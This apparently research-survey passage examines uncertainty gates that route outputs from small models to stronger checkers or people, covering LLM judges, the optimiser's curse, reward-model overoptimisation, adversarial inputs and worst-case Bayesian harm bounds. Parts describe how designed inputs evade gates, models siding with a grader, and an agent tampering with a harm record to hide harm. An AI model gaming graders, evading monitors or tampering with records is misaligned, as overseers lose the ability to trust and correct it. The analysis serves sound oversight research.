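To choose an uncertainty score, Piatrashyn and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3-80B, on 100 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. GPT-5.2 labelled 1,555 of the 2,411 actions as right and 856 as wrong. Mean token entropy best separated right actions from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.710, followed by sequence probability at 0.704 and perplexity at 0.684. Scores based on several samples took more computation but reached at most 0.671. Applying the three token scores to the reasoning instead of the action gave AUROCs of 0.596 to 0.682.

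An AUROC of 0.71 leaves many errors undetected. If the scores of right and wrong actions each followed a normal distribution with the same spread, the most doubtful 15% of actions would contain about 27% of the wrong ones. A random 15% would contain 15% of them, and the most doubtful 15% under a perfect ranking would contain 42%. Many of these errors do little harm, though, because GPT-5.2 also counted unhelpful actions as wrong, such as returning to a place the agent had already searched.

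For the main test, Piatrashyn and colleagues set each threshold on 100 practice runs, aiming for an average of five calls to the large model per run. The table shows how often the agent completed its task within 50 steps in 400 runs of ALFWorld and 200 of MiniGrid, a puzzle where the agent must find a key and unlock a door.

| Agent | ALFWorld | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 85.5% |
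| With random handovers to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| With handovers based on perplexity | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, the gate made 1,447 calls to GPT-5.2, about 15% of the 9,898 needed when GPT-5.2 worked alone. The agent did at least as well as GPT-5.2 alone on ALFWorld, but not on MiniGrid.

Most of the improvement on ALFWorld came from calling the large model at all, since random handovers achieved about 70% of the gain. Choosing handovers by perplexity added another 3.8 points, which is only about 1.3 times the standard error. The evidence is stronger across the tests together, because perplexity beat random handovers by 2 to 4 points in all four combinations of larger model and game tested with Qwen3-80B.

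On ALFWorld, the calls came mostly late in a run. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model becomes more uncertain as it gets deeper into a failing attempt. A call this late can still rescue a search for a lost object, but it can't undo an irreversible action. The handovers also changed which situations came up, so thresholds set on runs of the small model alone were slightly off. The perplexity gate on ALFWorld made 3.6 calls per run instead of five.

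### Judges that escalate

Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade other models' outputs. A small judge can act as the surrogate, and a larger judge or a person can act as the trusted checker.

Jung and colleagues improved the judge's confidence score by simulating several human annotators. They showed the judge five examples of one person's preferences, repeated this for five people and averaged the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4 Turbo, this reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 22 points to 10 and raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. They then used labelled examples to set thresholds so that, with high probability, the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a limit.

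In a test on summaries, the target was 90% agreement with the majority of human annotators. Mistral-7B judged first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4 Turbo. The system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits, in line with the intended 90% of splits. But it gave a verdict on only 55.7% of the pairs of summaries, and a person would have to judge the rest. These models are old, and stronger ones might cover more.

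Li and colleagues used JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. It costs 0.36% as much as GPT-6 Astra, which served as the checker. JEV did about as well as GPT-6 when the verdict could be found directly in the text, such as whether a document supports a claim, but much worse when the verdict had to be worked out. On logic puzzles, JEV was right 68.4% of the time and GPT-6 95.9%.

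JEV's confidence reflected much of this weakness. Li and colleagues chose each threshold using 100 labelled examples, then tested the gate live on two new sets of difficult comparisons. The gate sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, including 93% of those that JEV had judged wrongly. Overall accuracy was 90.2%, the same as GPT-6 alone, at 75.5% of the price.

JEV's confidence gave no useful signal when the judge checked general chatbot responses for false statements without a reference text. JEV agreed with only 53.5% of the human labels, yet its average confidence was 0.91. The AUROC was 0.498, so a gate would have done no better than random checks. GPT-5.4, a stronger judge, agreed with 56.0% of the labels, so escalating to it would hardly have helped.

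### When the checker is wrong

In engineering, the simulation's answer counts as correct. A language model or a person can be wrong, so the error that remains has two parts:

$$\text{total error} = \text{miss rate} + \text{routing rate} \times \text{checker's error rate on routed inputs}$$

Suppose a gate has a miss rate of 4% and sends 15% of inputs to a checker that gets 20% of them wrong. The total error is $4\% + 0.15 \times 20\% = 7\%$. If a perfect ranking of the inputs removed every miss and the other two rates stayed the same, the total error would still be 3%. Halving the checker's error rate instead would reduce the total only to 5.5%.

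The formula uses the checker's error rate on routed inputs, which can be far higher than its average error rate. The table applies the formula to Li and colleagues' results. Some figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded values.

| Test | Miss rate | Routing rate | GPT-6's error on routed inputs | Total error | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,850 benchmark items | 4.1% | 22.8% | 25.0% | 9.8% | 11.5% | 10.0% |
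| 1,610 held-out comparisons | 1.4% | 31.5% | 17% | 6.6% | 9.1% | 7.5% |
| 570 comparisons from the live test | 1.7% | 74.2% | 11% | 9.8% | 23.9% | 9.8% |

GPT-6, the checker, was wrong on 10% of all benchmark items but on 25% of the 1,106 that the gate sent to it, or about 277. These mistakes made up more than half of the remaining errors. JEV would have been wrong on 357 of the same 1,106 items, so sending them to GPT-6 removed a net of only about 80 errors.

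Some of these errors are mistakes in the answer key. A member of the research team rechecked 26 items that both judges had apparently gotten wrong on one benchmark, and found that the evidence didn't support the official label for 24 of them. GPT-6's true error rate on routed inputs is therefore probably below 25%.

The two models also fail on some of the same tasks, and passing those tasks to the larger model doesn't correct the errors. In the programming test, the larger model failed on 43 (44%) of the 97 tasks that the smaller one got wrong, compared with 19% of all tasks.

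A checker may be much weaker on questions that even experts find hard, such as which of two safety research proposals is better. Suppose a model matches the experts' choice on 60% of these pairs and a person does on 75%. If the gate sends 15% of inputs to the checker and misses errors on another 4%, the total error is 10% with the model as the checker and about 7.8% with the person. Both totals are correct only if the experts' choices are, and experts can disagree with each other.

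A checker's mistakes can also spread if the system learns from its answers. In *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the checker is a strong model that writes a general strategy for each question it receives, and the program adds the most relevant strategies to the weak model's later prompts. This reduced calls to the strong model by up to 48%. But the strong model was right on only 69% to 80% of questions in four benchmarks, so some stored strategies probably came from wrong answers. The weak model could then repeat those errors without calling the strong model again.

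### Which doubtful inputs are worth sending

Handing an input to the checker helps only if the surrogate is wrong and the checker is right, and it does harm in the reverse case. If the uncertainty score mainly flags questions that are hard for every model, the checker will receive many inputs that it can't answer either.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, puts this into a formula. For a gate between two models, the gain in accuracy over random handovers, averaged over all routing rates, is

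$$a_1(1-a_1)\left(A_1 - \tfrac12\right) - a_2(1-a_2)\left(A_2 - \tfrac12\right)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the accuracies of the small and the large model. $A_1$ is the AUROC of the small model's confidence for its own answers, and $A_2$ is the AUROC of that same confidence for the large model's answers. Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time and the large one 80%, and $A_1$ is 0.75. If the small model's confidence has no relation to the large model's errors, $A_2$ is 0.5 and the average gain is 6 percentage points. If $A_2$ is 0.7, the gain falls to 2.8 points, although the score is just as good at detecting the small model's errors.

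Bouchard also tested nine confidence scores on five benchmarks with a pool of eight models. Their AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.80. Two-model systems were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate on average than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing three or more models didn't improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and it never added more than 0.43 points.

The type of doubt mattered even among simulated scores that all had an AUROC of 0.9 for the first model's own errors. On a mathematics benchmark, handovers based on a score that tracked only those errors did 3.9 points better than random handovers on average, but they did 1.1 points worse if the score mostly tracked difficulty that the models shared.

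*EpiArb* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) therefore ranks inputs by how likely a handover is to correct an error. Its fast model chooses from a fixed list of options. Some of the model's internal components score the evidence for each option, and a final step combines that evidence with general expectations. The final step can drop the evidence from a clause such as "this credential has been revoked", so the gate checks for conflict between the earlier scores and the final answer.

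On 481 generated audit questions, the selected components disagreed with only 3 of the 413 right answers and favoured the correct option for 21 of the 68 wrong ones. The full method, which also corrected some answers without calling the checker, was 2.5 points more accurate than a gate based on the margin between the top two options. Both sent 20% of questions to the checker. On three public benchmarks where errors had other causes, the new score performed only as well as the margin.

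In one test on phishing emails, the slower model was 23.7 points less accurate than the fast one. Sending it all the emails would have added many errors, however well the gate measured the fast model's doubt. Engineers therefore need to test both models on the same labelled inputs before choosing which one to use as the checker.

### Certain, correct and harmful

All these scores estimate whether an output is correct, but a correct output can still do harm. Suppose a user tells an agent to free up disk space, and it deletes a folder that contains the only backups. The command is valid, it frees the space, and its tokens may all have probabilities close to 1. A gate based on these scores would accept it. It would also accept accurate instructions for making a poison.

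Part of the problem is that Shaikh's rule assigns the same loss $L$ to every wrong answer, although errors differ in severity. An engineer could set a higher $L$ for risky actions, which raises the threshold $q - \gamma/L$. But the threshold can never exceed $q$, the checker's chance of being right. If the small model's confidence is 95% and the checker is right 90% of the time, the rule never calls the checker, however harmful a mistake would be. That is reasonable if the only choice is between the two models' answers, but a dangerous action may need a better checker or a rule that blocks it until a person approves.

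A correct output can still cause harm, so the gate needs a separate estimate of the probability that the action causes harm in the given situation. Engineers would have to fit this estimate to examples labelled as harmful or harmless, and some researchers try to bound the probability with Bayesian methods. With this estimate, the gate can compare expected losses. A search with a 30% chance of wasting one minute has an expected loss of 18 seconds. A deletion with a 1% chance of destroying 1,000 hours of work has an expected loss of ten hours. A gate that considered only uncertainty would send the search to the checker and let the deletion through.

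## Does the gate hold when inputs are selected or designed to pass it?

A gate that works well on randomly drawn inputs often fails on inputs selected by a search. The search tends to pick candidates whose predictions are too favourable, and σ isn't necessarily larger for them. Inputs designed to pass the gate are even harder to catch, because the designer may know something about the right answer that isn't in the surrogate's data. Some guarantees cover every input, however it was chosen, but they rely on assumptions about the true function that engineers can rarely verify.

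### The best of a thousand

Suppose an engineer uses a surrogate to predict quality scores for 1,000 equally good wing shapes, then picks the shape with the highest score. If the surrogate's errors are independent and normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, that score will be about 3.2σ too high on average, because the shape with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error.

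| Number of candidates | Average overestimate for the winner | Chance that the winner's 95% interval contains the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 93% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 78% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | Almost zero |

The stated σ is right for every shape here, so a gate with a threshold on σ treats all 1,000 alike. If it accepts an average shape, it also accepts the winner.

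Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It occurs even when the surrogate's estimates are unbiased, as long as the engineer has some chance of picking a candidate that isn't the best. If the surrogate also overrates some types of candidate, the selected candidate will tend to be one of those types (*Decision System Engineering*, 2026).

The overestimate shrinks as the candidates' true scores move further apart. With three candidates, it is 0.54σ when their true scores are spaced 1σ apart and 0.07σ when they are spaced 3σ apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which originally gave 0.22σ for the 1σ spacing. Late in an optimisation, the remaining candidates are often nearly equal, so the larger overestimates are the relevant ones.

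### What a correct prior removes

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each raw estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. Suppose the true scores follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. For a raw estimate $v$, the posterior mean is

$$\mu = m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(v-m)$$

If all the shapes are equally good, $s$ is zero, every shape gets the prediction $m$, and the overestimate disappears.

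This works for any number of candidates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post, gives a short proof. Let $D$ be the data and $k$ the candidate that the engineer picks after seeing them. Because $D$ determines $k$, the expected true score of that candidate is

$$\mathbb{E}[y_k \mid D] = \mu_k$$

whatever rule the engineer used to pick it. The prediction for the best of a million candidates is then no more biased than the prediction for a random one.

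The proof assumes that the prior matches how the true scores vary, and that inputs are chosen using only $D$, with no other information about the true scores. A search that uses only the surrogate meets the second condition, but a person who designs an input may not.

The prediction μ of a Gaussian process is a posterior mean, so a search that uses it needs no further correction if the kernel and its settings are right. The correction can also change which candidate wins. A reader's comment under Luke Muehlhauser's essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) describes ten boxes of gold coins with numbers on their labels. One box has an exact label of 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels can be wrong by up to 19 either way, and the highest is 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

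A wrong prior brings the bias back, and ordinary tests may not reveal it. Suppose the true scores of 1,000 shapes and the errors in their raw estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. To avoid ruling anything out, an engineer sets the prior's standard deviation to 2.

| | Correct prior | Prior twice as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted score of the winner | 2.29 | 3.67 |
| Average true score of the winner | 2.29 | 2.29 |
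| Stated σ | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 95% intervals that contain the truth, random shapes | 95% | 97% |
| 95% intervals that contain the truth, winners | 95% | 70% |

With the wider prior, the intervals look slightly too wide on random shapes, yet three in ten miss the true score for the winners. A correction factor like the one in the bridge tool would cause more misses among the winners, because fitting it to random shapes would shrink σ. A conformal limit calibrated on random shapes isn't guaranteed to hold for the winner either, since a winner and a random shape aren't exchangeable.

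### Searching where the model is wrong

A prior can also be wrong about the shape of the function, and search then finds inputs where the surrogate is wrong but its uncertainty is low. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with a single variable $t$ between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line to its maximum at $t_0$, then drops to zero at $t = 1$. An analyst with unlimited, noiseless data fits a straight line through the origin.

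With $t_0 = 0.99$, the line is an excellent fit, with a root-mean-square error of 5.8% of the maximum. But the line keeps rising, so a search for the best outcome picks $t = 1$. The predicted outcome there is 99.5% of the maximum, but the true outcome is zero.

With unlimited data, the posterior of a Bayesian version of this straight-line model would narrow to a single slope, so its epistemic uncertainty would be zero everywhere, including at $t = 1$. Even if the engineer counted the remaining misfit as noise, the true value would lie 17 standard deviations from the prediction. Checking the result on a second dataset wouldn't help, because it would produce the same line.

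In their other example, the model can represent the truth, but the fitting method pulls its coefficients towards zero. Refugees go to city A or city B, and their chances of a job depend on a personal characteristic $x$ but not on the city. Nearly all past refugees went to B, so the data are enough to estimate the effect of $x$ in B, which is $b$, but contain little information about its effect in A. The method attributes half the effect to $x$ in general and half to $x$ in B specifically. The fitted model therefore predicts that people with a low $x$ would do better in A, and it predicts an average gain of about $0.2b$ per person when the real gain is zero.

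Bayesian uncertainty would help more here than in the straight-line example. With a wide enough prior, the split between the two coefficients would remain uncertain, as in Slavutsky and Blei's model with two input variables, so the gate would send predictions for A to the checker.

Bastani and colleagues also built a realistic simulation of refugee placement in which no policy could beat random assignment. The usual method, which evaluates a policy with predictions from a fitted model, still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of real placements had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The true gains may still be above zero, and one of the groups behind those studies has since established gains with estimates that don't rely on such a model. But the usual method can't show whether the gains are real, because it can produce similar figures when no gain is possible.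 Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in one management journal that estimated a policy's gains, and 53 of them relied on this method.

The candidate that looks best usually lies away from the data, for the same reason that searches drift towards false optima. The *AISC team report* (2023), from the AI Safety Camp research programme, notes that an optimiser therefore always relies heavily on prior information about how far to trust its surrogate. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski argues that strong guarantees for Bayesian methods often need at least one hypothesis in the model to be true. If all the hypotheses are only roughly right, so is their weighted average, and a hard enough search will find where it fails. Learning from past errors can correct a bias that shows up repeatedly,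 but not one at extreme values that have hardly ever occurred.

### What theory guarantees

The theory of Gaussian process optimisation includes one result that covers selected and designed inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true function $f$ satisfies

$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x)$$

for every input $x$ at once and at every stage of the search. Because the bound holds everywhere, it doesn't matter who picks the input or why.

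The multiplier β is much larger than the usual 1.96. In the version that Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020) use in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, it is

$$\beta = B + \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\left(\gamma + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}$$

where η is the checker's noise level, λ is the noise variance assumed in the model, and γ is the most that the evaluations so far could have revealed about the function. $B$ limits how complicated the function can be, as measured by the kernel. With $B = 2$, $\gamma = 20$, $\delta = 5\%$ and $\eta = \sqrt{\lambda}$, β is about 8.8. A gate that accepted only predictions with 8.8σ inside the tolerance would probably have no misses at all, but it would call the checker far more often than a gate that used 1.96σ.

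The engineer has to choose the right kernel and know $B$. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, ask what remains if the kernel is only approximately right. They assume that some function that meets the requirements lies within ε of the true function at every input. After $n$ evaluations, this mismatch can shift μ by up to

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\,\sigma(x)$$

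so the multiplier on σ has to grow as data accumulate. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 1$, the addition is 1 after 400 evaluations and 5 after 10,000. Suppose the engineer runs the checker on a single design over and over. With a prior variance of 1, σ there falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the possible shift stays close to ε however often the checker runs. A gate that looked only at σ would take the prediction to be more and more accurate.

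Their main results concern regret, which adds up how far each evaluated design falls short of the best one. Over $T$ evaluations, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order

$$B\sqrt{\gamma T} + \gamma\sqrt{T} + \varepsilon T\sqrt{\gamma}$$

The first two terms grow more slowly than $T$ for common kernels, so the average shortfall they allow goes to zero. The last term allows an average shortfall of about $\varepsilon\sqrt{\gamma}$, which doesn't go to zero.

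Bogunovic and Krause prove that no algorithm can avoid regret that grows in proportion to $\varepsilon T$. Their proof uses a function that is zero everywhere except at a single point, where its value is $\varepsilon$. A search will almost certainly miss that point and get zero every time.

One of their two main methods widens the confidence bounds and needs to know ε. The other does neither. It repeatedly evaluates the design with the largest σ, drops designs that look clearly worse than another, and repeats this with the rest. Because its bounds can be wrong, it may drop the best design, but it always keeps one that is nearly as good. This protects the search but is little evidence that a gate would hold, since the regret counts only designs that the checker has evaluated.

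The 2020 paper instead considers an adversary that alters the checker's results. The adversary knows the true function and all past choices, but the largest change it could make in each round, summed over all rounds, cannot exceed $C$. In the paper's example, the adversary lowers the results near the true optimum. The ordinary confidence-bound rule abandons that region early and spends the rest of its 50 evaluations around a worse peak.

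False results lower σ just as much as accurate ones, because σ depends only on where the evaluations took place. They also distort the predictions for similar designs. If the engineer knows $C$, adding $C/\sqrt{\lambda}$ to β makes the bound valid again but adds regret of order $C\sqrt{\gamma T}$. The average regret still goes to zero if $C$ stays fixed. If the adversary can alter every result by the same amount, $C$ grows with $T$ and the average regret is no longer guaranteed to go to zero.

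### Reward models under pressure

AI developers run this kind of search when they train a language model with a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict how people would rate an answer. The reward model is a surrogate for human judgement, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. Beyond some point, the score often keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

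Human ratings are expensive, so experiments usually replace the human raters with a larger "gold" reward model. Several early experiments tested whether an ensemble could prevent the decline. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores of small reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This penalty is the opposite of the bonus added for uncertainty when searching for better designs.

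In one test, Coste and colleagues selected the answer with the best combined score from up to 12,500 candidates for each of 1,000 prompts. If the errors were independent and all the answers equally good, choosing from 12,500 would overrate the winner by about 3.9 standard deviations of the error. They saw no overoptimisation when they used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but they did see it with the plain average when 25% of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimisation. Preventing it completely also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model, which keeps the answers closer to familiar ones.

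*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) repeated the reinforcement-learning test with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. Using three separate reward models helped. One model with three output layers reached a similar gold score with much less training.

Eisenstein and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2023. They also found that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But some faults remained because all the members gave high scores to the same kinds of bad outputs.

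Such shared errors limit how much averaging models' scores helps. Suppose five reward models each have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and half of the error variance is common to all five. Picking the best of 1,000 equally good answers by one model's score overrates the winner by 3.2. Picking by the average of the five scores overrates it by 2.5, and averaging more such models cannot reduce this below 2.3.

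As with the committees of force fields, disagreement between the models doesn't reveal the problem. If the errors are normally distributed, the average of the five scores is independent of their spread, so the scores are no more spread out for the winner than for any other answer. If the search also penalises disagreement, the winner will tend to have less disagreement than usual. A gate that used the same disagreement to decide which answers people should check would be more likely to accept the winner than an average answer.

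These experiments involve selection without any intent to deceive. Training might also produce a model that works towards whatever the grader rewards. To measure this, Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained models on synthetic documents stating that the grader rewarded one thing and the users or developers wanted another. If the documents had described only what the grader rewarded, a model that followed them might have assumed that users wanted the same thing.

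The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. The result comes from a single run, and siding with a grader is not the same as looking for its errors. Still, developers have reason to retest a gate as training continues, because a miss rate measured on an early version may not hold for a later one.

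### Could an ideal Bayesian model spot designed inputs?

An adversarial input for an image classifier is often an ordinary picture with a small change that makes the network misclassify it with high confidence. If such pictures lie outside the training data, a good posterior should assign them high uncertainty. Gal and Smith (2018) formalised this intuition as a theorem in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*.

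A prediction counts as confident here if its probability is above $1-\epsilon$ or below $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, for example. The ideal network must treat inputs as equivalent whenever the difference between them doesn't affect the right answer, as when a digit is shifted slightly to one side. It must classify all the training inputs and their equivalents perfectly, and its epistemic uncertainty must rise fast enough away from these inputs.

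The argument then goes like this:

1. The network's output is continuous, so around each training input there is a small region in which the prediction stays confident and doesn't change.
2. Outside all these regions, the epistemic uncertainty is so high that no prediction can be confident.
3. Every possible input therefore either gets the same label as a nearby training input or an unconfident prediction, which a gate would send to the checker.

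Gal and Smith stress that they haven't proved that such a network exists. Their definition of an adversarial input also leaves out a case that matters for a gate, because it covers only alterations that change the network's prediction. If altering one character makes correct code faulty and the network still confidently approves it, the gate lets an error through without contradicting the theorem.

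They tested the idea on artificial images of the digits 0, 1 and 4, for which they could calculate how typical each image was. They approximated the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that many researchers treat as the gold standard. The table shows how often a strong attack changed the label and how often random noise of the same maximum size did.

| Network | Small change: attack | Small change: noise | Larger change: attack | Larger change: noise |
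|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52% | 3% | 97% | 3% |
| Bayesian | 14% | 10% | 32% | 23% |

The attack was only slightly more effective than random noise against the Bayesian network, which also became much less certain about the attacked images. The ordinary network was almost certain of its wrong labels after the larger change. But the Bayesian network was nearly as uncertain about images with random noise, so a gate would have sent many of those to the checker too.

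Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that takes less compute, did worse. The uncertainty had "holes", regions far from the training data where it dropped to almost zero. The network confidently classified some images in these holes that looked like no digit at all. An ensemble of dropout networks had fewer holes but still had some.

In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues attacked Bayesian neural networks whose posteriors were approximated by several modern methods, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Even fairly simple attacks changed the networks' predictions and got past detectors based on their uncertainty. Feng and colleagues also found conceptual and experimental mistakes in earlier papers that had reported robustness.

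None of this contradicts the theorem, because real networks don't meet its conditions. Calculating the posterior more exactly isn't enough, because even an exact posterior can give low uncertainty where it should be high if the prior is poorly chosen.

### What the posterior leaves out

Even a perfect posterior can give the wrong probability for a deliberately chosen input. Suppose a surrogate reviews 1,000 code changes and gives each a 1% chance of containing a fault. Its prior is correct, and ten of the changes are faulty. A manager who picks a change using only the surrogate's predictions has a 1% chance of getting a faulty one, as the proof about selection implies.

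A contractor who knows which ten are faulty and wants to get one accepted will submit one of those. The chance of a fault is now 100%, but the surrogate's estimate is still 1% because its code and training data haven't changed. The proof no longer applies because the contractor's choice depends on information that isn't in $D$.

A Bayesian can include the contractor in the model. If 5% of contractors are hostile in this way and the others submit changes at random, the chance that a submitted change is faulty is

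$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.01 \approx 6\%$$

That is six times the surrogate's figure. But the 5% has to come from evidence about contractors. More examples of faulty and correct code can't supply it, because the surrogate's posterior describes uncertainty about how code maps to faults, not about why a person or training process chose that code.

The 5% may also change in response to the gate. If hostile contractors learn that the gate accepts anything below a 2% chance of a fault, they can concentrate on changes that the surrogate rates at 1%. Demski therefore treats deliberate selection as a problem for game theory, where making some decisions at random often helps because an opponent can't plan around them.

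## Can worst-case reasoning or random checks protect the gate?

Worst-case reasoning and random checks can each protect the gate, but only partly. A gate that acts on the worst plausible prediction of harm has a guarantee that holds even for inputs designed to fool it, as long as the true hypothesis is among those it considers. However, it may reject nearly every action. Random checks need no hypotheses, and they measure the miss rate and expose repeated faults, but they will usually miss a single bad output. An AI agent can also ask a mentor when it is unsure. Researchers have proved that such requests can become rarer over time, though often extremely slowly.

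### The worst plausible hypothesis

Averaging predictions over the posterior can make a dangerous action look safe if the theory that correctly predicts disaster has little weight. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that one of the theories being considered is right, and proposes using the most pessimistic prediction among those that are still plausible.

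Suppose three hypotheses remain after the data have come in:

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Predicted chance of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the last column, 0.111. If a weight of 0.1 counts as plausible, the worst case is 0.9. If it doesn't, the worst case is 0.05, which is less cautious than the average. The result depends heavily on the plausibility cutoff the engineer chooses, and Bengio and colleagues prove two bounds with different cutoffs.

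The first bound is for independent data, such as random samples from a fixed source. The gate picks the hypothesis $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product of weight and harm, which is C in the table. Once there are enough data, the chance of harm under the true hypothesis $\tau^*$ satisfies

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \le P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tilde\tau)$$

With enough independent data, the true hypothesis ends up with the largest weight. Another hypothesis can then have a larger product of weight and predicted chance of harm only if it predicts a higher chance of harm. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. If the true hypothesis still has a weight of only 0.1 and predicts a 50% chance of harm, its product is 0.05. A rival with a weight of 0.6 that predicts a 10% chance of harm has a product of 0.06, so the gate would use 10% instead of 50%.

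The second bound allows dependent data, which is more realistic for an agent whose actions affect what it observes next. The gate ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. For C that share is 0.1, so the gate keeps C if α is 0.1 and drops it if α is 0.2. If α is smaller than δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

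$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le \max_{\tau\ \text{kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D)$$

at every time and for every input $x$, where $D$ is the data so far. The proof rests on the fact that data generated by the true hypothesis rarely count strongly against it. The probability that its weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ.

If the three hypotheses started out equally likely, a 95% guarantee would require an α below 0.017, so the gate would have to keep C. With a million equally likely hypotheses, α would have to be below 0.00000005, and the gate would have to consider some extremely improbable ones.

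The second bound also covers inputs that someone has designed. In the earlier example, a contractor submits a code change that is certain to be faulty, but the surrogate gives it only a 1% chance of being faulty. That 1% may be the combined weight of the hypotheses under which the change is faulty. If the true hypothesis is one of them and the gate has kept it, the gate sends the change to the checker. But the surrogate gives the other 999 changes the same 1%, so the gate will probably send those too. Alternatively, the true hypothesis itself may give the change a 1% chance of being faulty, because nothing in the code reveals the fault. The bound then still holds but doesn't help, because it limits only the probability of a fault given the information available to the gate.

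### Fewer deaths, more rejected actions

Bengio and colleagues tested these gates in a simulated game with 10,000 episodes. In each episode, an agent chose one of ten actions per turn for up to 25 turns. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determined each action's average reward, and the agent began by treating all 1,024 possible strings as equally likely. The agent sought high rewards, but any reward above a fixed limit caused an explosion that killed it. Each gate rejected actions whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was above a threshold. The episode ended early if the agent died or the gate rejected all ten actions.

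| Gate | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true string | Almost none with a strict threshold, many with a threshold of 10% | Generally higher than for the posterior average |
| Posterior average | None with a strict threshold, many with looser ones | Generally lower than with the true string |
| Worst case, α close to 1 | Many | Higher, until early deaths reduce it |
| Worst case, α close to 0 | Few | Low, because the gate rejects almost everything |

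With α between these extremes, the worst-case gate performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse on both measures. The gate based on the first bound was about as cautious as the one based on the second bound with a low α, although the data in the game weren't independent. The worst-case gates were therefore either very restrictive or not clearly better than the posterior average.

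Even a gate with access to the true string can be dangerous if its threshold is too loose. An agent that accepts a 10% risk of death on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of dying.

Each string had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.00005. When α is above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. In a separate test without gates, the worst-case estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem requires, mainly because it overestimated the risk of safer actions. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

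### When the true hypothesis is missing

Both bounds require the true hypothesis to have positive prior weight. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and a model that contains only two hypotheses, one that the probability of heads is $p$ and the other that it is $1-p$. The posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other, however many times the coin is tossed.

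If $p = 0.9$ and heads stand for harm, the hypothesis with a 10% chance of harm is 729 times as probable as its rival whenever tails are three ahead. With an α of 0.01, the gate then drops the rival and puts the worst case at 10%, although the true chance is 50%. Collecting more data doesn't fix this. A search for acceptable actions will tend to find the cases where the error matters, as with other misspecified models.

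The record of harm can also become unreliable. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the record shows harm. As long as the record is accurate, both predict the same data, so the data can't distinguish them. If an agent causes harm and tampers with the record to hide it, the new data fit the second hypothesis better, and the first loses weight, perhaps very quickly.

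The gate therefore has the best chance of preventing tampering before any attempt has succeeded. Until then, if α is small enough, the gate will very probably have kept both hypotheses. If tampering itself counts as harm under the first hypothesis, the gate can reject the action.

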